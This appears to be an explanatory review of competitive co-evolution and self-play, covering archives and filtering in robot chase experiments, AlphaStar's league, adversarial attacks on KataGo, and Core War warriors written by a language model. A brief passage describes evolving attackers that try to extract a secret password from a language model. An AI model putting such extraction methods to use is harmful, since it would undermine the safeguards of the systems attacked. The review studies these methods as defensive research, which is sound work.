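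The omitted Vanilla columns contain only zeros apart from the isolated result mentioned earlier. However, Simione and Nolfi write that Vanilla made no progress "after the first 10,000 generations", which suggests some improvement at the beginning.

The overall pattern in the tables is more reliable than the exact entries. Comparing every sampled generation with all its predecessors would take up to 1,350 one-tailed t-tests across the two full tables, each test based on five runs, and Simione and Nolfi report no correction for the number of tests. Even if nothing had changed, a 5% threshold would produce about 68 false positives. A single false positive can raise an entry, because the tables record only the most recent generation that passes. Chance is still a poor explanation for entries that rise fairly steadily in eight columns and stay near zero in the other four, but it could easily have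 shifted the points at which progress seems to end. Since the tests could detect only improvement, a period of decline would appear as a lack of progress.

In a cross-test, Standard predators did significantly better against the final prey of the Simplified runs (p < 0.05) and the Vanilla runs (p < 0.001) than against the final Standard prey. Standard prey showed the same pattern against the three groups of predators. These results suggest that the full algorithm produced both the hardest prey to catch and the most dangerous predators.

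In another experiment, Simione and Nolfi put a pillar 10 cm wide in the middle of the arena, tall enough for a robot to hide behind. Standard and Simplified made progress at about the same rate as before, while Vanilla again made none after the first 10,000 generations. Predators did better overall than in the open arena, but this may not have been because of the pillar, since both robots now had the same top speed. The contrast between the versions therefore doesn't depend on one exact set-up, although both experiments used the same kind of chase.

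### Did behaviour become more complex?

Some of the evolved robots had impressive skills. Prey could flee forwards or backwards and switch between the two as the situation required. Predators would suddenly reverse to block a prey that kept trying new escape routes. To check whether behaviour had become more complex over time, Simione and Nolfi measured how much a robot's commands changed from one step to the next:

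c = Σ (|vₜ − vₜ₋₁| + |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|) / 2s

Here v is the speed at which the robot tries to move forward or backward, r is the speed at which it tries to turn, and s is the number of steps. A predator that circles steadily scores close to zero, and one that keeps reversing scores much higher.

By the end of the runs, Standard robots had the most complex behaviour and Vanilla robots the least. Complexity increased until generation 90,000 in the Standard runs and generation 110,000 in the Simplified runs, but it didn't change significantly in the Vanilla runs. Complexity was strongly correlated with performance against the final opponents in both versions with a filter (between 0.90 and 0.96), but the correlation was close to zero in Vanilla.

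These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each seems to be based on about 15 sampled generations, and any two quantities that both rise during a run will be strongly correlated, even if they are unconnected. A robot that jittered uselessly would also score highly on the measure. Simione and Nolfi accept that the measure wouldn't suit every kind of robot, and they don't claim that better strategies are always more complex. Some improvements made behaviour simpler or left its complexity unchanged. The Standard prey, for instance, kept getting better until generation 120,000, long after complexity had stopped rising.

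### Is the filter responsible for the progress?

The Simplified runs show that progress doesn't depend on grouping the opponents or weighting the ranking. Standard won the cross-test, so at least one of these features probably helps, but the comparison doesn't show which because Simplified removed both.

Simione and Nolfi attribute Vanilla's failure to its lack of a filter. This explanation is not straightforward, because a Vanilla agent's fitness is its average against all 80 opponents, the same average that Simplified uses for its ranking. In the worked example, Vanilla would give variant 1 a fitness of 0.38 and its parent 0.40, and reject the variant immediately. Vanilla therefore tests every mutation in the same way that Simplified tests ten agents after 100 generations.

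Vanilla wasn't short of computation either. These figures are calculated from the descriptions of the algorithms, with one episode per pairing:

| | Standard or Simplified | Vanilla |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that evolve at a time | 10 | 80 |
| Training opponents | 10 | 80 |
| Withheld opponents | 70 | 0 |
| Agents replaced in 100 generations | At most 10 | Up to 80 |
| Mutants tested in 150,000 generations | 1.5 million | 12 million |
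| Matches in 150,000 generations | About 16 million | 960 million |

Vanilla tested eight times as many mutants and played about 59 times as many matches, yet made almost no progress, so another factor in the table must explain the difference.

Withholding opponents may work as Simione and Nolfi intended. Vanilla selects every mutation by its results against the same 80 opponents, so its agents can overfit to that set. In the other versions, 70 opponents have no influence on which mutations survive during a phase. An agent that does well against them at the end of the phase therefore has some ability to generalise, at least to other members of the same population.

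Training on a few opponents may also let agents pass through temporary losses. Suppose a predator needs two changes to reach a better strategy, and the first lowers its average against the whole prey population. Vanilla rejects the first change, so the predator can't build on it with the second. In the other versions, the first change can survive if it helps against the ten training opponents. The program checks the overall average only at the end of the phase, when the second change may have made up for the loss. If this is the reason, the most important feature of the filter is that it waits until the end of the phase.

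Slower turnover could have a similar effect to an archive. In every phase, at least 70 of the 80 existing agents survive unchanged. After a full turn of five phases, at least 30 of the agents from the start of the turn remain, so the other side still faces many of the opponents it faced before. In Vanilla, mutated copies can replace all the agents in every generation, and the whole population can shift towards the same current weakness.

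Miconi and Channon had used slow turnover in an earlier method. Their program repeatedly picks two members of one population, plays both against the same opponent, and records a defeat for whichever scores lower. It removes an individual only after a fixed number of defeats, so good individuals stay for a long time and keep facing new tests. Miconi and Channon call such a population a "self-maintaining archive". The Generalist algorithm's population may work much like an archive too, although the algorithm doesn't store past individuals separately.

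Simione and Nolfi also justify making each side wait while the other evolves by citing experiments by Milano and colleagues, in which agents evolved better when their environment changed at a moderate rate than when it changed every generation. Vanilla seems from its description to have used the same 500-generation turns, though this isn't explicit. If it did, the turns alone can't explain the difference, but Vanilla's opponents could still change much more from one turn to the next.

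Two controls would help separate these explanations. In the first, the program would rank the 90 agents using only the ten training opponents and leave everything else the same. If progress stopped, that would show that the results against withheld opponents matter. In the second, it would still evolve only ten agents at a time but train them against all 80 opponents. If progress continued, slow turnover would be the more likely cause, since nothing would be withheld. Simione and Nolfi ran neither control and don't report how many evolved agents the ranking rejected. If it rejected very few, filtering could hardly explain such a large difference.

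### Why passing the filter is no guarantee

Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that doing well against a limited number of validation opponents doesn't, in theory, guarantee global progress, but they argue that it can still be a good sign of it. They cite the biologist Andreas Wagner's point that the number of solutions that work under every condition in a set falls exponentially as the set grows. An agent that does well against enough opponents may therefore have a general strategy.

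The argument depends on how different the opponents are. Eighty prey that share the same few tactics may amount to only a few separate conditions. Even if few strategies do well against all 80, those that do may be closely fitted to these particular prey, so their rarity doesn't by itself show that they are general. Nolfi and Pagliuca tested a later version of the method in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, and one generally effective champion predator spun harmlessly on the spot whenever a certain prey moved back and forth in front of it.

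## Archives and filtering compared at equal cost

Archives and filters both use computing time to protect old abilities, so a fair comparison has to give them the same amount. Nolfi and Pagliuca compared three archive methods with a revised Generalist algorithm on the robot chase. They ran each method ten times and stopped every run after 75 billion simulation steps, which is about 238 years of simulated chasing at ten steps a second.

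### Four methods, one budget

The robots, their neural networks and the procedure for improving them were the same throughout. The procedure was OpenAI-ES, an evolution strategy that works from a parent network instead of picking out the best mutants:

1. The program makes 40 slightly altered copies of the parent.
2. Each copy plays one episode against each of ten opponents.
3. The program combines the 40 alterations, giving more weight to those that scored well, to estimate which change to the parent would raise its average score.
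4. It moves the parent's connection weights in that direction. Part of each earlier move carries over as momentum.

Nolfi and Pagliuca point out that momentum also favours changes that helped against earlier opponents. All four methods therefore had a slight memory of them, even without an archive.

| Method | Parents on each side | Training opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 1 | Ten random past champions |
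| Maxsolve* | 1 | Ten random members of an archive limited to 25,000 |
| Archive* | 10 | Ten random members of a shared archive |
| Generalist | 80, of which ten train at a time | Ten members of the current population |

Archive is the ordinary hall of fame. Archive* evolves ten separate populations on each side, and each population adds its best individual to one shared archive every generation. A predator can then meet champions from ten prey populations, which may have developed different tactics, instead of many versions of one prey.

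Maxsolve* adapts de Jong's MaxSolve. According to Nolfi and Pagliuca, the original rule for deleting individuals works only if an agent that beats B also beats everyone B beats, which isn't true of the robot chase. Their version divides the run into ten phases and compares archived individuals by their average scores against the opponents of each phase. Suppose, with three phases, that prey X averages 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, while prey Y averages 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7. Y is never worse and sometimes better, so X is dominated and the program may delete it. Prey Z, with 0.2, 0.8 and 0.3, stays because it does best against the middle phase's opponents. Once the archive reaches its limit of 25,000, the program deletes one randomly chosen dominated individual per generation. Nolfi and Pagliuca chose that limit after trying several sizes but don't report those results.

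The Generalist keeps its filter from the earlier version, but most of the other steps are new:

| Step | 2021 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing ten training opponents | The fittest from each of ten groups | The ten that do best against the chosen agents |
| Choosing ten agents to train | The best agent against each training opponent | At random |
| Training | 100 generations, one mutated copy per agent | 20 generations of OpenAI-ES |
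| Order of evolution | The two sides take turns | Both sides evolve in parallel |
| Deciding who stays | Ranking weighted by the strength of the opponents | Trained agents replace the worst parents they outperform against all 80 opponents |

The first row follows the pseudocode. The accompanying text instead describes a random choice meant to vary the opponents. If the pseudocode is right, the new version is closer to the Simplified algorithm of Simione and Nolfi, which also trained agents on the strongest opponents without grouping them.

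With the same number of steps, methods with more parents complete fewer generations. If every episode ran its full length, a method with one parent on each side would use 800,000 steps per generation and complete about 94,000 generations. With ten parents on each side, Archive* would complete about 9,400 and the Generalist about 8,900, though each Generalist parent would train in only some of them. Captures shorten episodes, so the actual numbers were higher, but the difference was still roughly tenfold. Filtering takes about 5% of the Generalist's matches if both sides use the same table of results.

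### The champions' scores

Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from each run, and each of the 40 predators played each of the 40 prey. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Method | Predators' average score | Preys' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 (0.382) | 0.511 (0.415) |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 (0.401) | 0.552 (0.419) |
| Archive* | 0.415 (0.414) | 0.613 (0.403) |
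| Generalist | 0.572 (0.381) | 0.720 (0.369) |

The Generalist ranked first for both predators and prey, with a statistically significant advantage over every other method. Its predators scored about twice as high as those from the plain archive. Two of them scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods, and two Generalist prey did equally well against the other methods' predators.

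The standard deviations are large for scores between 0 and 1, so many contests must have been lopsided, with the predator either catching the prey early or hardly ever catching it. An average of 0.572 therefore doesn't describe a typical chase. The standard deviations measure the spread of individual results, not the uncertainty of the averages. If the 400 results behind each average were independent, its standard error would be about 0.02, but they come from only ten runs per method, so the real uncertainty is larger.

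The cross-tests, which use the formula explained earlier, give the same winner. Each entry is the advantage of the first method over the second:

| Comparison | Predators as agents | Prey as agents |
|---|---|---|
| Maxsolve* over Archive | 0.05 (p = 0.270) | 0.04 (p = 0.933) |
| Archive* over Archive | 0.15 (p = 0.001) | 0.17 (p = 0.003) |
| Archive* over Maxsolve* | 0.04 (p = 0.112) | 0.12 (p = 0.044) |
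| Generalist over Archive | 0.12 (p = 0.007) | 0.27 (p = 0.001) |
| Generalist over Maxsolve* | 0.13 (p = 0.001) | 0.23 (p = 0.001) |
| Generalist over Archive* | 0.14 (p = 0.001) | 0.24 (p = 0.001) |

This formula varies the opponents, so the right-hand column is evidence about predators and the left-hand column about prey. The Generalist's values are larger on the right, which means its predators were further ahead than its prey. This is consistent with the 40-by-40 test.

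Nolfi and Pagliuca counted a result as significant if p was below 0.0167, which corrects for three comparisons, although each column contains six. Correcting for six would lower the threshold to 0.0083 but would not change which results are significant. Their conclusion that Archive* outperforms Maxsolve* goes beyond what these tests show, because although Archive* had the higher averages, neither cross-test between the two was significant even at 0.0167.

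### Steady progress and setbacks

Nolfi and Pagliuca also ran master tournaments between robots from the start of the run and from the end of each of its ten phases. With every method, later robots usually did better than earlier ones against opponents from future phases. Only the Generalist's average results improved at every step. Those of the three archive methods occasionally fell, but rose more often.

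Results for the final robots show a similar difference. Generalist robots scored higher the older their opponents were, all the way back to the start of the run. For Archive and Maxsolve*, this pattern held for only the last four phases. For Archive*, it held for the last three phases with predators and the last five with prey. Further back, some older opponents were at least as hard for the final robots as newer ones. The final robots' scores alone can't show whether those older opponents were unusually good or the final robots had lost the ability to beat them.

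This pattern explains two statements that seem to conflict. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* concludes that "all the considered methods lead to global progress in the long term", but its abstract calls the Generalist "the only algorithm capable of producing global progress during evolution". Suppose one method's scores against a fixed set of opponents go 0.30, 0.35, 0.41, 0.45, and another's go 0.30, 0.38, 0.34, 0.45. Both have made progress by the end, but only the first improved at every step. The paper's conclusion is about the overall change. The claim in the abstract makes sense only if "progress during evolution" means progress without setbacks, because the results show that the archive methods also made global progress.

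The tests are good evidence that the Generalist produced better final robots, but weaker evidence that its global progress was uninterrupted. The published curves average ten runs, so one run could have had a setback that the average concealed. The opponents in the tests behind those curves also came from the same run as the agents. The 40-by-40 test included opponents from independent runs, but it measured only the end result.

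### A good predator with a simple weakness

The last section ended with a predator that one prey could set spinning by moving back and forth. That predator was one of the ten Generalist champions. In another case, an Archive* prey circled a predator anticlockwise and kept provoking the same attack, which the prey could easily avoid. Nolfi and Pagliuca describe such failures as rare among the champions.

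Weaknesses like these barely affect an average score. Losing completely to one of 40 prey lowers a predator's average by at most 0.025. The filter is even less sensitive, because each opponent counts for only one eightieth of the result. A predator that fails against one prey but gains 0.02 against each of the others will still score higher overall. Averaging is acceptable if the goal is to maximize expected utility, but not if it is to maximize the worst-case score.

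### Is it the filter or the eighty parents?

The Generalist had 80 parents on each side, while the archive methods had one or ten, and the results suggest that this difference matters. Archive and Archive* choose opponents in the same way and differ mainly in the number of parents, yet Archive* scored 0.133 higher with predators and 0.102 higher with prey. These gains are nearly half of the Generalist's advantage over Archive, and they required no filter. Archive* achieved them even though each of its parents had only about a tenth as many generations in which to improve.

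Extra parents provide more varied opponents and give the experimenter more distinct robots to choose a champion from. In the Generalist, they also compete with one another. A trained agent can replace the worst of the 80 parents, so poor lines of descent disappear and good ones multiply. The ten populations in Archive* never replace one another, so a population stuck with a poor strategy stays in the search until the end. Competition between parents could improve the search even if the program judged them only by their training opponents.

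Still, population size is unlikely to explain everything. In Simione and Nolfi's earlier experiments, plain co-evolution failed with 80 individuals on each side, while the filtered version seemed to work with only 20. But those experiments used a different evolutionary method and, as the last section explained, didn't isolate the filter.

The methods also differed in their choice of opponents. The Generalist trained its agents on strong members of the current population, whereas the archive methods may have suffered from the fading pressure described earlier.

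Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, found that the choice of opponents can have a large effect. They evolved varied sets of strategies for each side of three games and changed only how the program chose opponents for the next generation. In one game, a fast cat that turns slowly chases a slower mouse that turns instantly. The best cat won 56.7% of its contests when the program chose strong opponents that ranked their rivals differently, compared with 39.5% when it chose opponents at random. The gap for the best mouse was much smaller (87.4% against 85.3%). The better method played extra matches to choose opponents, so the two methods didn't use exactly the same amount of computation. The result still shows that part of the Generalist's advantage could come from its training opponents.

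Nolfi and Pagliuca did not run a control without an archive or a filter. The progress they saw with all four methods may be partly due to OpenAI-ES and its momentum, since the plain version that failed in 2021 used simpler mutations. They also tested only one task, and they developed or adapted three of the four methods themselves. They call for tests in other competitive settings.

### Later work

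No other group appears to have repeated the comparison. As of June 2026, *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* had four citations in Scopus and two in Web of Science, according to its record at the authors' institute.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports the later experiment that comes closest to combining an archive with a filter. It used a language model to rewrite programs that play a three-a-side maritime capture-the-flag game. New champions joined the pool of opponents, as in a hall of fame. The system first scored candidates over three games per opponent, then retested the most promising over 20. It also gave extra weight to the opponent that was hardest for the current champion.

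With all three features, the final program scored 0.521 on a measure that combined wins and winning margins. It scored 0.385 without the retest and 0.450 without the champions. Removing all three gave 0.432, higher than removing only the retest. Each of these scores comes from a single run. When Li and colleagues ran the full method three times with the same language model, its score had a standard deviation of 0.108, so chance could account for much of the difference.

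Their retest also isn't filtering in the sense used here, because it plays more games against the same opponents. It can remove candidates that were lucky, but not candidates that are good only against those opponents. In the Generalist, too, the filter may help partly by measuring the trained agents more accurately, since they play ten episodes per generation during training and 80 in the final evaluation.

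### A fairer comparison

A decisive experiment would vary the archive and the filter separately and keep everything else the same. Every version could have 80 parents on each side, train ten at a time with OpenAI-ES, and let trained agents replace the worst parents. The rule for choosing among current opponents should also be the same. The versions would then differ only as follows:

| Version | Training opponents | Matches that decide who stays |
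|---|---|---|
| Neither | Ten current | Eight against each training opponent |
| Archive only | Five current, five archived | Eight against each training opponent |
| Filter only | Ten current | One against each of the 80 current opponents |
| Both | Five current, five archived | One against each of 40 current and 40 archived opponents not used in training |

Each decision uses 80 matches per agent, so a filtered version can't win just because it measures agents more accurately. If "filter only" beat "neither", the most likely cause would be the withheld opponents, because the number of parents and the competition between them would be the same. If the two did equally well, the Generalist's advantage probably came from something other than its filter.

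The combined version is worth testing because each remedy might catch failures that the other misses. Archived opponents could reveal that agents have lost abilities no current opponent requires, and withheld opponents could reveal that agents are overfitted to the archive.

With ten runs per version, this experiment would need 40 runs, the same number as the original. Repeating the two filtered versions with 20 parents would help to measure the effect of population size. Testing the champions after, say, 5, 20 and 75 billion steps would show whether the best method depends on the budget. When the budget is small, validation can use more of it than its benefits justify. *RoboPhD* (2026), which improves AI agents automatically, gives an example with a limit of 1,500 evaluations. One method could try only about seven candidates when it used 200 validation examples, but about 13 with 100. Across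 two methods, the smaller validation set gave better final scores in all eight comparisons.

The final test should use fresh opponents, such as champions from a separate group of runs. *VACE* (2026), which alternates between training an AI agent and revising the software around it, lists repeated use of one validation set as a possible source of bias.

The analysis should also treat runs, not matches, as the independent observations. *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) does this in comparing six combinations of learning method and neural network. It averages the results of its 135 sets of contests within each group of matched runs before comparing the combinations. The best learning method depended on the type of network, so the proposed experiment would need at least a second kind of controller and a second game before its ranking could serve as general advice.

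## Using these remedies in self-play with neural networks and language models

The robot chase uses small neural networks and short episodes. Most large game-playing systems instead train by self-play, in which a neural network plays against itself or saved copies of itself. As in the chase, the network's score depends on its opponent. A network that plays only its latest version wins about half its games however much it improves, and its score does not drop if it would lose to a version from last week.

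In self-play, a learning rule adjusts the network's connection weights after a batch of games so that moves that led to wins become more likely. These gradient updates are much better directed than evolution's random mutations, but the old network is lost unless the program has saved a copy, called a checkpoint. There is also often only one line of descent, so training lacks the reserve of a population of 80, where some individual may still have an ability that the others have lost.

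Saving checkpoints takes few resources, but playing against them may take a lot of computation. For the simulated wrestlers described next, each round of learning used 409,600 time steps of play. Researchers therefore have to choose which old versions to use as opponents.

### How far back to sample

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained agents with simulated bodies to compete in physical games. When agents trained against only the latest version of their opponent, one side got ahead early and the other couldn't recover. Training against random older versions was more stable.

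Bansal and colleagues then varied how far back the program could go when sampling past versions as opponents. They tested four sampling rules in a sumo game, in which two humanoids or two four-legged "ants" tried to knock each other over or push each other out of a ring. They trained one agent with each rule and played the four against one another, comparing only agents that had trained on the same amount of play. Some games ended in draws.

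| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of the history | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| Whole history | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training on the latest version gave the fewest wins for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best rule for choosing opponents differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps and teaches its opponent nothing, while an untrained ant is still a reasonable opponent in a small ring. Each rule apparently had only one training run, so some of these differences could be luck. Still, the humanoid result is a reason not to sample evenly from a hall of fame when its oldest members are hopeless.

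Bansal and colleagues also found that agents trained for a long time became good against their own opponents but did poorly against agents from runs with a different random seed. To counter this, they trained three networks together, each playing against current and past versions of all three. The best humanoid trained this way clearly beat the best of three trained separately, but there was little difference for ants. The shared pool works like the shared archive in Nolfi and Pagliuca's robot experiment, which also did better than an archive with a single line of descent.

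### Sampling by difficulty in the AlphaStar league

In 2019, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind used a more elaborate pool, which they called a league, to train AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II. The league contained main agents, saved copies of past players, and exploiters. Some exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents, and others trained to find weaknesses in the whole league. Saved copies of the exploiters joined the league, so the main agents had to learn to beat them too.

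The main agents played roughly a third of their games against current versions of themselves, which kept up the pressure to respond to new strategies. In most of the rest, the program favoured past players that they found difficult. If w is the agent's win rate against an opponent, one such rule gives that opponent a weight of (1 − w)². A second rule, w(1 − w), favours evenly matched opponents. For a pool of three opponents, the rules divide the games as follows:

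| Win rate (w) | (1 − w)² | Share of games | w(1 − w) | Share of games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 23% | 0.25 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 76% | 0.09 | 21% |

The first rule responds to forgetting automatically. If the agent's win rate against the easy opponent falls from 0.9 to 0.5, that opponent's share of games rises from 1% to 19%. But the program has to detect the fall first, and it initially plays only about nine of every 1,000 games against that opponent. The rule also gives the most weight to an opponent that always wins, even though such an opponent is uninformative. The second rule gives that opponent no weight, so it is safer for an agent that is losing nearly every game.

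Either rule changes the goal of training. An agent that plays three quarters of its games against its hardest opponent comes closer to maximising its worst result than its average score over the pool.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned by playing itself and is far stronger than any human professional at normal settings. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a network solely to beat it. The attacker played a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to its weights.

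The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. After Wang and colleagues blocked that trick with a fixed rule, a second attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones and then capture the group. This is called the cyclic attack, after the shape of the group, not after cycling between strategies. Training the second attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

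The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. Some researchers had expected such loops to become rare among highly skilled players. The attack was also simple enough that a strong Go player on the research team learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The attack that worked on KataGo's latest network also worked on an intermediate checkpoint, but not on a much weaker early one. Opportunistic changes could produce this pattern, since KataGo had never played such an opponent in training. But attacks on the early checkpoint didn't work well on later ones either, and Wang and colleagues conclude that each checkpoint has its own weaknesses.

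These results are consistent with self-play producing global progress on average, since KataGo beats nearly every opponent that isn't built to exploit it. The attacks measure something closer to its worst case, where its high average strength gave little protection. Results between strong players can hide the same kind of weakness. In the card game Legends of Code and Magic, *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched head to head were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, although it tested each defence only once.

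### Attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, initially as the starting points for 0.08% of its self-play games. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. The table gives attackers' win rates, one of them from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. "Visits" are the positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

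| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
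| KataGo, May 2024, with positions from newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't rank the defences fairly, because the attackers had different amounts of training. Some samples were also small, with 50 games at ten million visits and 40 at 100,000. More search clearly helps against a given attacker, but at ten million visits a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

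The nine-round defence is the closest to an arms race with an archive. In each round, Tseng and colleagues had KataGo play the latest attacker in 18% of its training games and itself in the rest, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The training data still included games from all earlier rounds, so KataGo didn't have to forget old attacks to learn new ones.

With at least 16 visits per move, the final KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. This is historical progress, but it didn't carry over to new attackers. The ninth attacker produced the 42% in the table. Another attacker was trained from an early version of the original one, without playing against the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo. Its win rate dropped to 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence had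 helped, but most of the successful attacks were still variations on the same ring-shaped trap.

The experiment in the last row of the table tested whether KataGo was vulnerable to the cyclic attack because of its type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and the attack beat it too. They suspect the cause is self-play itself, since an agent whose only opponent is a copy of itself may never explore positions that both misjudge. The experiment can't show whether the cause is self-play or a more general weakness of neural networks.

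KataGo has since released its own transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, an announcement from a company that sells Go analysis, credits them with stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. There appears to be no published attack on these networks. They may resist the old attacks, but stronger average play did not guarantee resistance in earlier networks. Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues both suggest training with varied populations or with methods that aim for an equilibrium, but neither group tested these on Go.

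### Language models that write the competitors

When a language model writes the competing programs, it takes over the role of mutation. It reads a program and rewrites it, instead of changing a few numbers at random. A single rewrite may produce a completely different strategy, even one that random mutation would need many steps to reach.

The largest relevant experiment uses Core War, a 1984 programming game in which programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to make one another crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4.1 mini write and revise the warriors.

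They first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Evolving against a fixed opponent produced specialists. Together, the evolved warriors beat 89.1% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

In the main experiment, each round worked like this:

1. The program starts with the champions of all previous rounds as possible parents.
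2. The language model revises a warrior, which then fights the last K champions, all in the same memory.
3. The program files the new warrior by how much memory it uses and how many processes it starts. The warrior replaces the one already filed under that description if it scores higher.
4. After many revisions, the best warrior becomes the round's champion.

Kumar and colleagues varied K, the number of past champions, from 1 to 10, with 96 runs from different starting warriors. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduced the number of three-way loops among the champions by 77%. This is good evidence that a longer memory makes their results less intransitive, but not direct evidence that the search cycles less.

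They also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. The average share that a champion could beat or tie rose over the rounds at every value of K, so the search made progress against outside opponents even when it trained against only one past champion (K = 1). But even those runs had a memory, because all old champions remained available as parents. The filing system in step 3 also preserved variety, and the search did significantly worse without that system.

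A larger K also puts more warriors into each battle, so it changes the game as well as the length of the memory. Kumar and colleagues point out that each new champion matters less as the list of opponents grows, which may also have weakened the hall of fame in the robot chase. They show one warrior that beat 80% of the human programs, but they chose it for its strong performance, so it isn't typical.

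### When an archive made no clear difference

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) compared keeping one strategy per side with keeping an archive. Its main game was a chase much like the cat-and-mouse game in the last section. A language model wrote each strategy as code, and every method produced 250 strategies per side.

One method kept only the current pursuer and evader. The most successful archive method added a new strategy if it was different enough from the stored ones, and otherwise kept the better of the new strategy and its nearest neighbour. The archive served more as a source of parents than as a set of tests, because it gave the model varied examples to build on.

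In a tournament between the best strategies from each method, only this archive method had strong strategies on both sides, but the differences between methods weren't statistically significant. Even a control in which the model was given no results produced good pursuers. Dharna and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned the relevant techniques from textbooks and public code. If so, we can't learn much about archives from a game this familiar.

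Another experiment used a puzzle game in which attackers try to make a language model reveal a secret password. The archives collected attackers that together could beat the first six levels. None beat the seventh, which combines the defences of four earlier levels, because no single attacker could handle all four. An archive can therefore preserve every necessary skill without producing an agent that combines them.

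Dharna and colleagues evolved defenders that, within ten iterations, stopped all of a chosen set of 18 successful attackers. They infer that automated self-play would probably fix such weaknesses as soon as it found them. The Go experiments give reason to doubt this, because KataGo also learned to beat its existing attackers but then lost to retrained ones. Evolving new attackers against the finished defenders would be a stronger test.

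### Fluctuations in a cyber-defence simulation

In *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics*, Hemberg, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved teams of attackers and defenders for a simulated computer network. In some versions, a language model made the mutations. When both sides evolved, their scores fluctuated, with lower and briefer peaks than when only one side evolved.

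Because the scores are relative, the lower peaks don't mean that co-evolution produced worse teams. The fluctuations don't prove cycling either. Hemberg and colleagues ran six trials with populations of ten, and they didn't test the finished teams against unfamiliar opponents.

Playing saved champions against each other could settle part of the question. If all ten attackers meet all ten defenders in each generation, 20 generations take 2,000 pairings, and a full master tournament between the 20 champions on each side would add only 400. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) has a similar gap. It followed a single line of eight generations for each set-up and left tests against historical attacks to future work.

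### No selection by withheld opponents so far

Longer histories, parallel lines of descent and preserved variety have each been tested directly at least once in these larger systems, but filtering apparently hasn't. None of these experiments used withheld opponents to decide which agents to keep, and no other published experiment with self-play networks or language-model competitors appears to have done so. Kumar and colleagues used their 317 human-written warriors to evaluate the champions, not to select them, and Tseng and colleagues used their separately trained attackers the same way.

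Adding a filter to the Core War search would take little extra computation. Six of the last ten champions could serve as training opponents, and the other four could be withheld for validation. If a round tries 1,000 warriors and repeats each battle 20 times, as in the experiment with fixed opponents, it uses 20,000 simulations. Playing the ten best warriors against each withheld champion 20 times would add 800, or 4%. Champions from parallel runs would be better validation opponents, because those from the same run may also be the candidates' parents. The control should use the extra 800 simulations to retest the same ten warriors against their training opponents.

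A single self-play network has no population to filter, so the program could instead test several recent checkpoints against networks from independent runs, keep the best and resume training from there. This would guard against choosing a checkpoint whose high average depends on familiar opponents. It would do less about rare weaknesses like KataGo's, which ordinary opponents almost never expose. Finding those requires trained attackers, which took 18 times as much computation to train as the defender in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds. The final test would also need at least one new attacker.
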